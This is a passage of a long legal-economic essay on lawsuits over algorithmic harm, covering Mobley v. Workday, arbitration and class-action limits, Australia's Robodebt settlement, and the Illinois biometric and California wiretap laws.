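Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that rejected him. This avoids a hundred separate suits, but the discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the point in July 2024, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*.

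In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older workers would not be an agent, because it has no part in the decision. Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

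Mobley had no data on other applicants, so he needed another way to suggest a disparity. Judge Lin compared his rejections from more than 100 jobs to one employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants like him. The comparison is generous to Mobley, since a weak résumé could also explain the rejections, but a complaint only has to be plausible. Mobley also cited research on biased hiring models.

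Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he argued that Workday knew about the unequal results, and the law requires more than knowledge. Judge Lin said he could ask to restore those claims if discovery revealed intent. A disparate impact claim can therefore give a plaintiff access to documents that may then support the more valuable claim of intentional discrimination.

### Finding the other applicants

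In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other older applicants. She reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older people has the same answer for everyone it scored. Workday objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep its victims uninformed.

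Applicants often don't know whether an employer had switched on Workday's AI features. The plaintiffs wanted people to pick employers from a list of Workday's customers, and Workday objected that publishing the list could hurt its competitive position, HR Dive reports. The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a compromise:

1. Applicants list every employer they applied to through Workday in the period that the claim covers.
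2. An outside administrator checks their answers against a confidential list of employers that used the AI features, and invites those with a match to join.
3. The lawyers ask those employers how the software rated each person.

The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and advertise it on social media, although Workday's own platform would have reached applicants directly. The administrator had to warn people that employers would learn their names if they joined. People had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Winston Cooks, and more than 15,000 did. Lin also put the burden on the plaintiffs to show, after evidence disclosure, that the software had not recommended the people in the group.

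### Who has the data?

The plaintiffs then asked for Workday's tests of its tools for bias and its customers' data on applicants, both of which could show a disparity directly. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could mention in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias without having to disclose the results.

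This ruling gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. Maatman and colleagues, who defend employers, recommend doing so. Privilege may encourage some companies to look for problems they would otherwise prefer not to know about, but it also keeps the most relevant evidence from the people affected.

The customers' data raised a different problem, because a party has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Workday's contracts state that each customer owns its content. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) concludes that employers may have to produce the data themselves if they receive a subpoena. Yet some employers that the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution. Under the test that Cen and colleagues propose, a judge could count the vendor and its customers together as the side that holds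 the evidence, which would make it much harder for employers to defend sending plaintiffs to the vendor.

Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the workforce statistics it had prepared for the government. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the figures may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organizations that use its software.

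The plaintiffs had more success on the scope of the case. On June 22, 2026, Lin let their claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the ruling could expose California-based vendors to that law even when the applicant lives elsewhere.

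On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class action, which also covers race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
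- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- Two different companies built the three features, and each employer chose its own settings.

The missing age data is the most serious of these problems, because nobody can compare older and younger applicants without it. The data is missing partly because of the ruling on customers' data, so Workday is relying on a gap that its own contracts helped create. The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail at any employer, with or without a biased tool. Lin will hear both motions in March 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing age claims, its members will have to pursue their claims individually.

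### When the outputs are enough

Some plaintiffs don't need access to the software. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the EEOC accused the tutoring company of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The agency could also see the age pattern in results across applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing, and Stewart cites the case as an example of success through output patterns.

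This was possible because the software asked for a date of birth, applied a fixed cutoff, and let the applicant change one answer and resubmit. Nobody had to explain a model or estimate a small difference in rates. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, by contrast, gives the employer a rating such as "good" or "low" that the applicant doesn't see and a recruiter may or may not act on, so an applicant who changed a graduation year and was rejected again would learn nothing from the second rejection.

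The plaintiff in *iTutorGroup* was also a government agency, the EEOC. It can demand records while it investigates a charge, before anyone sues and without first persuading a judge that a complaint is plausible. That power can help an applicant who needs data to write a plausible complaint but cannot get the data until a judge accepts one.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

That route has largely closed for disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and directed the EEOC to review those it had pending. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. Private suits remain available, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

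Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, filed a charge with the EEOC in 2023 alleging that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this burdened women more than men. The agency began investigating in January 2024 but later closed the case under the new policy. Cross sued to reverse that decision. As Maatman and colleagues recount, a federal judge dismissed her suit in November 2025 for lack of standing, holding that courts are not the place to demand more investigations from the executive branch. The judge suggested that she sue Amazon directly, but she would then have to get Amazon's records on quotas and drivers through discovery, at her own or her lawyer's expense.

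## What does a suit cost, and what does it pay?

Few tenants, job applicants or shoppers can pay a lawyer by the hour to sue over a bad score or a face scan they didn't consent to. Their lawyer usually works for a share of the award, often a third, and earns nothing if the case fails, so the likely fee has to exceed the likely cost for the case to be worth taking.

### One claim for $1,000

Suppose a company owes one person $1,000 in statutory damages, the amount BIPA sets for a negligent violation and the most FCRA allows for a willful one. A lawyer who takes a third of that gets $333.

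The best figures on what lawsuits cost are more than a decade old. *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013), from the National Center for State Courts, uses a 2012 survey of experienced trial lawyers about how many hours a typical case takes and what they charge. The median cost per side of a case that goes to trial was $43,000 for a car accident, $88,000 for an employment dispute and $122,000 for professional malpractice. Just opening the car accident case took 12.5 hours and cost about $2,400, seven times the lawyer's $333. Inflation since 2012 would add more than 40% to these costs.

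Most cases end long before trial, so they usually cost less than cases that are tried. The *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) asked lawyers about federal cases that closed in late 2008. The median cost was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants, while one plaintiff in twenty spent $280,000 or more. Prices have risen by a little over half since then, so the plaintiffs' median is about $23,000 in today's money. Newer figures are hard to get. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the questions but drew only 91 replies, too few to support any conclusions.

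A suit over an algorithm is likely to cost more than the median. In a follow-up analysis, *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lee and Willging, 2010) estimated that plaintiffs who requested electronic records spent about 37% more than plaintiffs in otherwise similar cases. Each dispute over those records added about 10%, and each expert deposition about 11%. A plaintiff with one of each would spend roughly two thirds more.

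The expert's own fee can matter even more. Hannaford-Agor and Waters put the median fee in car accident cases at $5,000 per expert. Testing a hiring or tenant-screening model takes much longer, because the expert has to set up the system, run it on suitable data and defend the method in court. Their survey did not cover such work, but if we assume 200 hours at $400 an hour, the audit would cost $80,000.

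Fee-shifting helps with part of this. Under BIPA and FCRA, courts usually base the fee that a losing company pays on hours worked and local rates, so it doesn't depend on the $1,000. But the lawyer still bears the risk of losing. A lawyer who does $23,000 of work on each of ten cases and wins eight collects $184,000 for work worth $230,000. The Supreme Court held in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992) that judges cannot add a premium for this risk under the usual federal fee-shifting laws.

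Fee-shifting also doesn't always cover the audit. BIPA and Title VII let a winning plaintiff recover expert fees. FCRA provides only for costs and a reasonable attorney's fee, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that such wording does not cover expert fees. A consumer who needed an $80,000 audit to win $1,000 under FCRA would end up $79,000 worse off.

Lawyers who rely on fee-shifting therefore have good reason to choose violations that are easy to prove, against companies that will settle before the bill grows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found this pattern in individual consumer finance suits that reached federal court between 2010 and 2012. Almost all the consumers had lawyers, and half the suits closed within 127 days. Nearly half definitely settled, about 40% more probably did, and consumers established the company's liability in only about 7%.

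In principle, a person can also bring a $1,000 claim in small claims court without a lawyer. The Bureau looked at courts serving about 85 million people and found that consumers filed fewer than 870 small claims against the main credit card companies in 2012. Those companies filed over 41,000 cases against individuals in the same courts, nearly all of them probably to collect debts.

### Ten thousand claims at once

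Now suppose the company wronged 10,000 people in the same way and owes them $10 million. The cost of a suit rises much more slowly than the sum at stake. Lee and Willging estimated that a 1% increase in the stakes went with a 0.25% increase in the plaintiff's costs. If that ratio held, a case worth 10,000 times as much would cost only ten times as much. That stretches the estimate beyond the cases it came from, and class actions tend to last longer, which makes them more expensive. But Lee and Willging found no extra cost from class allegations themselves.

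A cautious lawyer might budget $500,000. Only one federal plaintiff in twenty spent more than $420,000, adjusted for inflation, and the audit adds $80,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that, in settlements with enough data to compare, lawyers received 24% of the cash that companies paid.

| | One person, no fee-shifting | One person, fee-shifting | Class of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
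| Sum the company owes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Lawyer's fee if the company pays in full | $333 | Hours worked at local rates | About $2.4 million |
| Likely cost of a contested case | $23,000, or $103,000 with an audit | The same | $500,000 with an audit |
| When a lawyer would take it | Never | When the violation is easy to prove and the company will probably settle | When the expected recovery is above about $2.1 million |

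The class case is attractive but risky. With a 24% fee, the lawyer breaks even on a recovery of about $2.1 million, which is 21% of what the company owes. If the chance of success is 50%, the settlement has to reach $4.2 million, or about $417 a person, for the lawyer to break even on average. That chance may be optimistic. Only 15% of the class suits in the Bureau's data had produced an approved class settlement about two to four years after filing, although many of the others ended early, before the lawyers had spent much.

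A cap on class damages can make a suit unprofitable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act limits punitive damages in a class action to $500,000. A lawyer's 24% share of that is $120,000, about a quarter of the suit's budget, so the suit covers its costs only if the class can also prove large actual losses.

### Arbitration clauses and class bans

Many companies can block class actions with a contract term. Vincent and Liza Concepcion got phones that AT&T had advertised as free, and AT&T charged them $30.22 in sales tax. A court combined their suit with a class action alleging fraud. AT&T pointed to its contract, which required customers to arbitrate disputes individually.

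California's supreme court had earlier refused to enforce such class bans in standard-form consumer contracts if disputes were likely to involve small sums and the customer alleged a scheme to cheat many people. In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides this rule. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that class arbitration is slower, costlier and more formal than the process Congress wanted to protect, and that it puts huge sums at risk with almost no room for appeal.

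AT&T's terms were unusually generous. The company paid the costs of any nonfrivolous claim, and a customer who won more than its last written offer would get at least $7,500 and twice the lawyer's fees. The trial judge thought customers would probably do better under these terms than in a class action. But Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, quoted an earlier judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". AT&T could also avoid the bonus by offering the full $30.22, so the terms gave a lawyer little reason to take the case.

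The same strategy would work for the company that owes $10 million. If one person in a hundred complains and the company pays each of them in full, it spends $100,000 and keeps the other $9.9 million.

In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a ban on class proceedings against merchants who accused the card company of breaking antitrust law. Proving the claim required an expert analysis costing several hundred thousand dollars or more, and no merchant could recover more than $38,549. The majority held that the merchants still had the right to pursue the remedy, even if it was not worth the expense. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, summed up the ruling as "Too darn bad". She argued that the Court had failed to protect the statute, since courts would never enforce a contract that simply banned antitrust claims. A consumer with a $1,000 claim that depends on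 an $80,000 audit is in the same position as the merchants.

An arbitration clause binds only people who agreed to it, or whom a court treats as having agreed. Someone whose face a shop camera scans has usually signed nothing, and a tenant may have no contract with the company that screened them. Employees, bank customers and app users usually do have contracts, and some chatbot companies put arbitration clauses in their terms of service. Ormerod (2022), in *Privacy Qui Tam*, notes that terms of service can also defeat a privacy claim on the merits, because BIPA and the Wiretap Act both let the company argue that the user consented.

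### The claims that never appear

Few people with arbitration clauses in their contracts use arbitration, which suggests it is not a practical substitute for court. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined records from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the main provider, for six consumer finance markets with tens of millions of customers, including credit cards, bank accounts and payday loans. Consumers and companies together filed an average of 616 individual cases a year between 2010 and 2012. About 25 a year involved a consumer's claim for $1,000 or less. Of the 52 such cases from 2010 and 2011, arbitrators decided 19 and awarded the consumer something in four of those.

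Individual suits in federal court were also rare, at roughly 1,150 a year. Class settlements made about 32 million people a year eligible for relief, according to the Bureau's summary, *CFPB Study Finds That Arbitration Agreements Limit Relief for Consumers*.

Companies seldom used their arbitration clauses against individuals. Card issuers known to have a clause tried to force arbitration in 5.7% of individual suits and about 65% of class suits. Only two class arbitrations began in three years. Fewer than 7% of cardholders whose contracts had a clause knew that it stopped them from suing in court.

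Critics fairly objected that the study had no data on the terms of arbitration settlements, which may have been better than the awards. But better settlements wouldn't explain why so few people used arbitration. In 2017 the Bureau issued a rule barring companies from using these clauses to block class actions, and Congress overturned it the same year.

Arbitration clauses also cover many workers. Estlund (2018), in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, estimated how many employment claims disappear. Her method compares about 60 million employees whose employers require arbitration, 56% of the non-union private workforce, with the 44% who can go to court:

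1. Arbitrations: doubling the AAA's annual average of 2,563 cases, on the assumption that it handles about half, gives 5,126.
2. Court claims: 26,300 federal suits, 195,000 state suits and 350,000 workers covered by group suits over wages make 571,300.
3. Expected arbitrations: if workers with arbitration clauses pursued claims at the same rate, there would be between 320,000 and 727,000, depending on how many of the court claims came from workers who actually had clauses.

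On these figures, fewer than 2% of the expected claims reach arbitration. The weakest number is the 350,000, because Estlund assumed 7,000 group suits with 50 workers each. Without those claims, the expected total falls to between about 124,000 and 282,000, and the share that reaches arbitration is still only 2% to 4%.

Some of the missing claims may never have existed, because large employers use arbitration more often and may break the law less, and some settle complaints internally first. Estlund acknowledges both possibilities but doubts that they explain the whole gap.

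Her explanation is that lawyers turn these cases down. Surveys she cites suggest that experienced employment lawyers accept only about a tenth of the people who approach them, even when court is available. In arbitration, employees won something in 19.1% of AAA cases between 2003 and 2013, with a median award of $36,500. In federal court, plaintiffs won 29.7% of discrimination cases, with a median award of $176,426. Multiplying each win rate by its median award gives about $7,000 for arbitration and $52,000 for court. A lawyer who keeps a third would expect about $2,300 from an arbitration case and $17,500 from a court case, though this comparison is crude because the two groups may bring different cases.

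The Economic Policy Institute estimated that 24.7 million American workers have lost the right to bring a class claim. In May 2018, shortly after Estlund's article appeared, the Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers may impose bans on class claims.

### Mass arbitration

Companies had made arbitration look fair by promising to pay most of the fees. Plaintiffs' lawyers realized that this promise could be very expensive if enough people filed claims at once, so they recruited thousands of clients, often through online advertising, and filed a separate demand for each.

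In February 2020, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers who said it had misclassified them as independent contractors. The American Arbitration Association charged $1,900 a case, so DoorDash faced about $9.5 million in fees before any arbitrator considered the claims. At that rate, a company facing 10,000 people with $1,000 claims would owe $19 million in fees, nearly twice the total value of the claims. The claimants' lawyers could therefore expect a good settlement without proving much.

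In one of the largest campaigns, about 75,000 owners of Amazon's Echo speakers filed arbitration demands alleging that the Alexa voice assistant had recorded them without consent. In 2021 Amazon dropped its arbitration clause, so its customers could sue in court again.

The arbitration providers then changed their prices and procedures. Since January 2024, the AAA has applied special rules when the same or coordinated lawyers file 25 or more similar demands. The company pays a flat $8,125 to open the whole batch and the claimants pay $3,125, with fees for individual cases due later. In the example, the company's opening bill would fall from $19 million to $8,125. Lawyers must affirm that the information in each demand is correct, and a "process arbitrator" first decides preliminary questions, such as whether the claimants met the filing requirements. JAMS, another large provider, adopted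 similar procedures in May 2024 for 75 or more demands, but only for parties who have agreed to them.

These changes address a legitimate complaint. Some batches included people who had never been customers, and the old fees put pressure on companies whether or not the claims were sound. But the changes also remove much of the pressure that made small claims worth bringing.

Courts have limited both consumers and companies in mass arbitration. About 35,000 Samsung users accused the company of breaking BIPA by scanning faces in the photos on their phones. Samsung refused to pay its AAA fees, which exceeded $4 million, and in July 2024 a federal appeals court declined to make it pay. The court held that the users had not proved they had arbitration agreements with Samsung, and that the AAA's rules left the fee dispute to the AAA. That October, the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's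 terms, which sent customers to a newer arbitration provider that would decide a few test cases and apply the results to everyone else.

Mass arbitration is also a weaker substitute for a class action than it appears from the numbers. Each client has to hear about the campaign and sign up, so people who never discovered the harm still get nothing.

### What do claimants receive?

Many class settlements pay only the people who send in a form. Among the 105 settlements for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could calculate a claims rate, the average was 21% and the median 8%. Weighting the settlements by class size gives 4%, or 11% without one class of 190 million people. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 study, *Consumers and Class Actions*, used records of 149 settlements from seven companies that administer them. The median rate was 9%, and the weighted average was 4%.

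If the company pays a fixed sum, a low claims rate can leave money over even after every claimant is paid in full. Suppose the class of 10,000 settles for $4.2 million and the lawyers take 24%, which leaves about $3.2 million. If 9% of the class claims, paying those 900 people the full $1,000 each would leave about $2.3 million. The settlement has to specify whether the rest goes to the claimants, a charity or back to the company. Class members who don't claim get nothing and usually lose the right to sue.

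Automatic payment avoids this problem, and about 130 of the 419 settlements in the Bureau's study used it for at least some class members. It works when the company knows whom it harmed and how to pay them, as a bank does. Settlement payments are often small. Settlements in the study paid or promised at least $1.1 billion in cash to 34 million people, an average of about $32.

The best-known settlement over algorithmic harm paid more than most. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 for making face templates from their photos without the consent that BIPA requires. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, then raised the offer to $650 million after Judge James Donato questioned whether it was enough. Donato approved the settlement in February 2021.

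| Facebook face-recognition settlement | |
|---|---|
| Total paid | $650 million |
| People in the class | About 6.9 million |
| Total divided by everyone in the class | About $94 each |
| People who claimed | About 1.6 million, or 22% |
| Payment to each successful claimant | $397 |
| Lawyers' fees | $97.5 million, or 15% |

The claims rate was more than twice the median the FTC found. Facebook could notify people through its own service, and the claim form was simple. Each claimant received about 40% of the $1,000 minimum for a negligent violation, while the 78% of the class who didn't claim received nothing. Payments went out in 2022, seven years after the first suit. The lawyers' share was low for a class action, but it came to about $60 per claimant.

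### Who sues when it doesn't pay?

Public-interest groups take cases without expecting a profit. They aim to change the law or stop a practice, and they pay for the suits with donations, grants or government funds. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, backed Robert Williams's suit over his wrongful arrest in Detroit. Such groups can afford only a few suits, so they look for clients whose cases would help many others.

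Litigation funders are investors who pay a suit's costs in return for a share of the award. In countries where the loser pays the winner's legal bills, they may also cover that risk. A funder can let a law firm bring a large class action when the firm could not carry $500,000 in costs for several years. Funders will not back a $1,000 claim or a suit that seeks only a court order, because neither offers a return.

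Australia's Robodebt case shows how different kinds of lawyers can build on each other's work. From 2015, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software averaged each person's annual income across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have underreported their income, and the government demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise.

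Tribunal decisions, news reports, an Ombudsman's report and a Senate committee report failed to stop the scheme, according to *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025). Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, then brought a test case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. The parties settled in 2020, and a judge approved the terms in 2021. According to Fraser and Stardust, the government agreed to repay over A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation and legal costs, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

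Robodebt was easier to sue over than most automated decisions. The same unlawful calculation affected hundreds of thousands of people, so one argument covered them all. People had repaid nearly A$2,000 each on average, which made the total large enough to interest a commercial firm. The government also had a record of every payment and could refund people without asking them to file a claim.

Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, academics and campaigners about why there has been so little litigation over algorithmic harm. They identify better funding as one of the main needs, partly because a plaintiff who loses in Australia may have to pay the other side's costs. The Robodebt settlement ended that class action without a binding ruling that later plaintiffs could rely on.

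## Why were the Illinois biometric law and the California wiretap law used so much?

Lawyers who work for a share of the award look for violations that are cheap to prove and affect many people in the same way. Violations of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) meet both conditions, and plaintiffs have brought hundreds or thousands of suits under these laws in a single year. But BIPA took effect in 2008 and drew almost no suits until 2015. CIPA's section on "pen registers", which later produced a wave of suits over websites, went unused in civil cases from its passage in 2015 until about 2023. The wording of these provisions did not change during those years, so it cannot by itself explain the later suits.

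### A thumbprint at an amusement park

Illinois passed BIPA after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and left its customers unsure who would end up with their data. Before a company collects someone's biometrics, the act requires it to tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a signed release.

*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counted 909 BIPA cases filed in federal courts between January 2015 and September 2024. Of these, 12 were filed in 2018 and 173 in 2020. The count leaves out cases that stayed in state court, where most BIPA class actions begin, because nobody collects those records systematically.

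The growth came partly from the spread of fingerprint clocks and face recognition. Legal uncertainty had also discouraged suits. The act lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue, but it was unclear whether that included someone who had suffered no loss. If it did not, hardly anyone could have collected the $1,000 the act sets for a negligent violation, because a fingerprint scan rarely causes any loss.

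In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue under the biometric law without showing any harm beyond the violation of their rights under it. In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to a Six Flags park, where he had to scan his thumb to get the season pass his mother had bought online. She learned of the scan when he came home, and neither of them had signed a release. He never went back, but the park kept his print.

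A lower appeals court held that a "technical violation" without some further injury did not make him aggrieved. All seven justices of the state supreme court disagreed, for these reasons:

- Illinois's consumer fraud law requires actual damage before a person can sue. BIPA contains no such condition, so the court would not add one.
- Illinois courts had held since 1913 that a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, whether or not they lose money.
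- BIPA gives people control over their biometrics, and a company that skips the consent step takes that control away. The court considered this a real injury, partly because nobody can replace a fingerprint as they can a Social Security number.
- Private suits are the act's only means of enforcement. Making people wait for further harm would defeat a law meant to prevent it.

Fensom and colleagues attribute much of the rise in federal filings to this decision, and the timing is consistent with that. In *Bryant v. Compass* (2020), a federal appeals court removed a second obstacle. The case concerned workplace vending machines that took fingerprints, and the court held that collecting a fingerprint without informed consent is a concrete injury because the person loses the chance to refuse. A BIPA consent claim could therefore go ahead in state or federal court.

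Workers brought 58% of the federal cases and consumers 42%. Most of the workers' cases (83%) involved fingerprints, and most of the consumers' cases (84%) involved faces. Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers sue more because they have less choice. A phone owner can switch off a face scan, but an employee who refuses to use the time clock may not get paid. Iris scans appeared in only 1% of cases, probably because governments are the main users and BIPA does not cover state and local agencies.

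### A violation with every scan

Two Illinois Supreme Court rulings in February 2023 greatly increased what companies might owe. *Tims v. Black Horse Motor Carriers* gave plaintiffs five years to sue, and *Cothron v. White Castle*, decided two weeks later, addressed how many violations a plaintiff could count in that period.

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant and had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use a computer. The company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. It argued that she had sued too late because a person can lose control of a fingerprint only once, at the first scan after the law took effect. The court rejected this argument by four votes to three, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). Business Law Today's *That’s a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* explains the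 majority's reasoning that a system that checks a finger against a stored copy has to capture the finger again each time, so every scan without consent is a new violation.

White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former employees. That is about $1.8 million each, the equivalent of 1,800 scans at $1,000 per scan. According to Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm that defends companies, the majority said it had to apply clear statutory language whatever the consequences. The dissenters thought that a person loses privacy in a fingerprint only once, and that counting every scan would reward people for waiting to sue.

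The *Cothron* majority also helped defendants by reading BIPA's damages as discretionary, because the act says that a winning plaintiff "may recover" the fixed sums and nothing in it suggests that legislators wanted to destroy businesses. That reading soon affected the first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict. Richard Rogers, a truck driver, had to scan his fingerprints at the automated gates of rail yards owned by BNSF Railway. In October 2022 a federal jury found 45,600 violations, one for each driver, and the award was $228 million, or $5,000 each. After *Cothron*, the trial judge set the award aside so that a new jury could decide the amount. BNSF settled for $75 million, about $1,645 per driver before legal fees.

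### Illinois cuts the price

The legislature responded by amending BIPA, and the governor signed the amendment on August 2, 2024. It lets companies collect consent by electronic signature and limits a person to "at most, one recovery" for repeated scans by the same method. Under that limit, White Castle would owe its 9,500 employees between $9.5 million and $47.5 million for collecting their fingerprints, compared with the $17 billion it had feared.

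Plaintiffs rushed to file between the vote on the 2024 amendment and the governor's signature, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026). Class action filings then fell by 65% in 2025. The amendment's cut in damages probably explains much of the drop, although lawyers consulted for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) thought other factors contributed.

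The amendment did not specify whether it applied to suits already in court. Most federal trial judges in Illinois thought it did not apply to them. Judge Elaine Bucklo ruled that it did, then reversed herself four months later. Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* recounts that another judge, in a case that became part of the appeal, thought per-scan damages "could jeopardize" the defendants' ability to stay in business. When the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, heard argument in February 2026, one judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*).

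Under Illinois law, when an amendment gives no starting date, changes to people's rights and duties apply only to the future, while changes to procedures and remedies also apply to pending cases. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit put the amendment to the biometric law in the second group. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* explains that legislators had changed only the section on damages and left alone the section that forbids collecting biometrics without consent. The plaintiffs objected that lower damages change how companies behave, so the amendment was more than procedural. The court answered that every remedy affects behavior to some degree, so their test would turn almost any change in damages into a change in rights.

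*Clay* also weakens the guarantee of $1,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the court read "at most" as setting a maximum, so a judge may award less. A lawyer can no longer estimate the value of a suit simply by multiplying the number of class members by the statutory sum.

Illinois state courts don't have to follow *Clay*, because a federal court's reading of state law does not bind them. The Seventh Circuit could have referred the question to the Illinois Supreme Court, as it had in *Cothron*, but considered the state's precedents clear enough. State trial judges had already disagreed on the question. As of May 2026, no Illinois appellate court had ruled on it, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Law360's *Biggest Illinois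 Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers nevertheless expected the decision to lower settlements.

*Clay* may also send more cases to those state courts. A company can usually move a class action to federal court only if more than $5 million is at stake. If each worker can recover only once, a class of 1,000 could claim at most $5 million before legal fees, even for reckless violations. A company sued by a smaller class might therefore have to defend itself in state court, where judges could still allow damages for every scan.

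Large class actions remain very expensive for companies. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against class certification, the ruling that lets a suit proceed for a whole group. The $32.5 billion in the title equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, without counting repeat scans. In October 2026, potentially thousands of truck drivers also won the right to continue a fingerprint class action against Union Pacific (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*).

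### How a wiretap law came to cover websites

California passed CIPA in 1967 to stop people from tapping phones and telegraph lines. Plaintiffs who sue over websites mainly use three of its sections:

- Section 631 bans wiretapping, which includes reading the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved.
- Section 632 bans eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without that consent.
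- Section 638.51 bans the use of a pen register or a "trap and trace device" without consent or a court order. A pen register logs outgoing contacts, such as the numbers a phone dials, and a trap and trace device logs incoming ones.

Plaintiffs applied the wiretapping section to websites first. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a man requested an insurance quote on a site that recorded his session, and he accepted its privacy policy only afterward. The Ninth Circuit held that consent has to come before the recording. Many sites ask for consent after recording starts or not at all, so lawyers had many possible defendants.

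The pen-register theory followed in July 2023. In *Greenley v. Kochava*, a case about a data broker's code inside mobile apps, a federal judge in San Diego noted that the statute defines a pen register as a "device or process" and held that software can be a process. Lawyers then applied the same reasoning to web pages. When a page contains another company's tracker, the visitor's browser sends that company's server the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Plaintiffs argued that an IP address is the same kind of addressing information as a dialed phone number.

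The pen register theory let plaintiffs avoid the difficult parts of a wiretap claim. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) explains that they did not have to show that a website's tracker captured the contents of a communication or that the visitor reasonably expected privacy.

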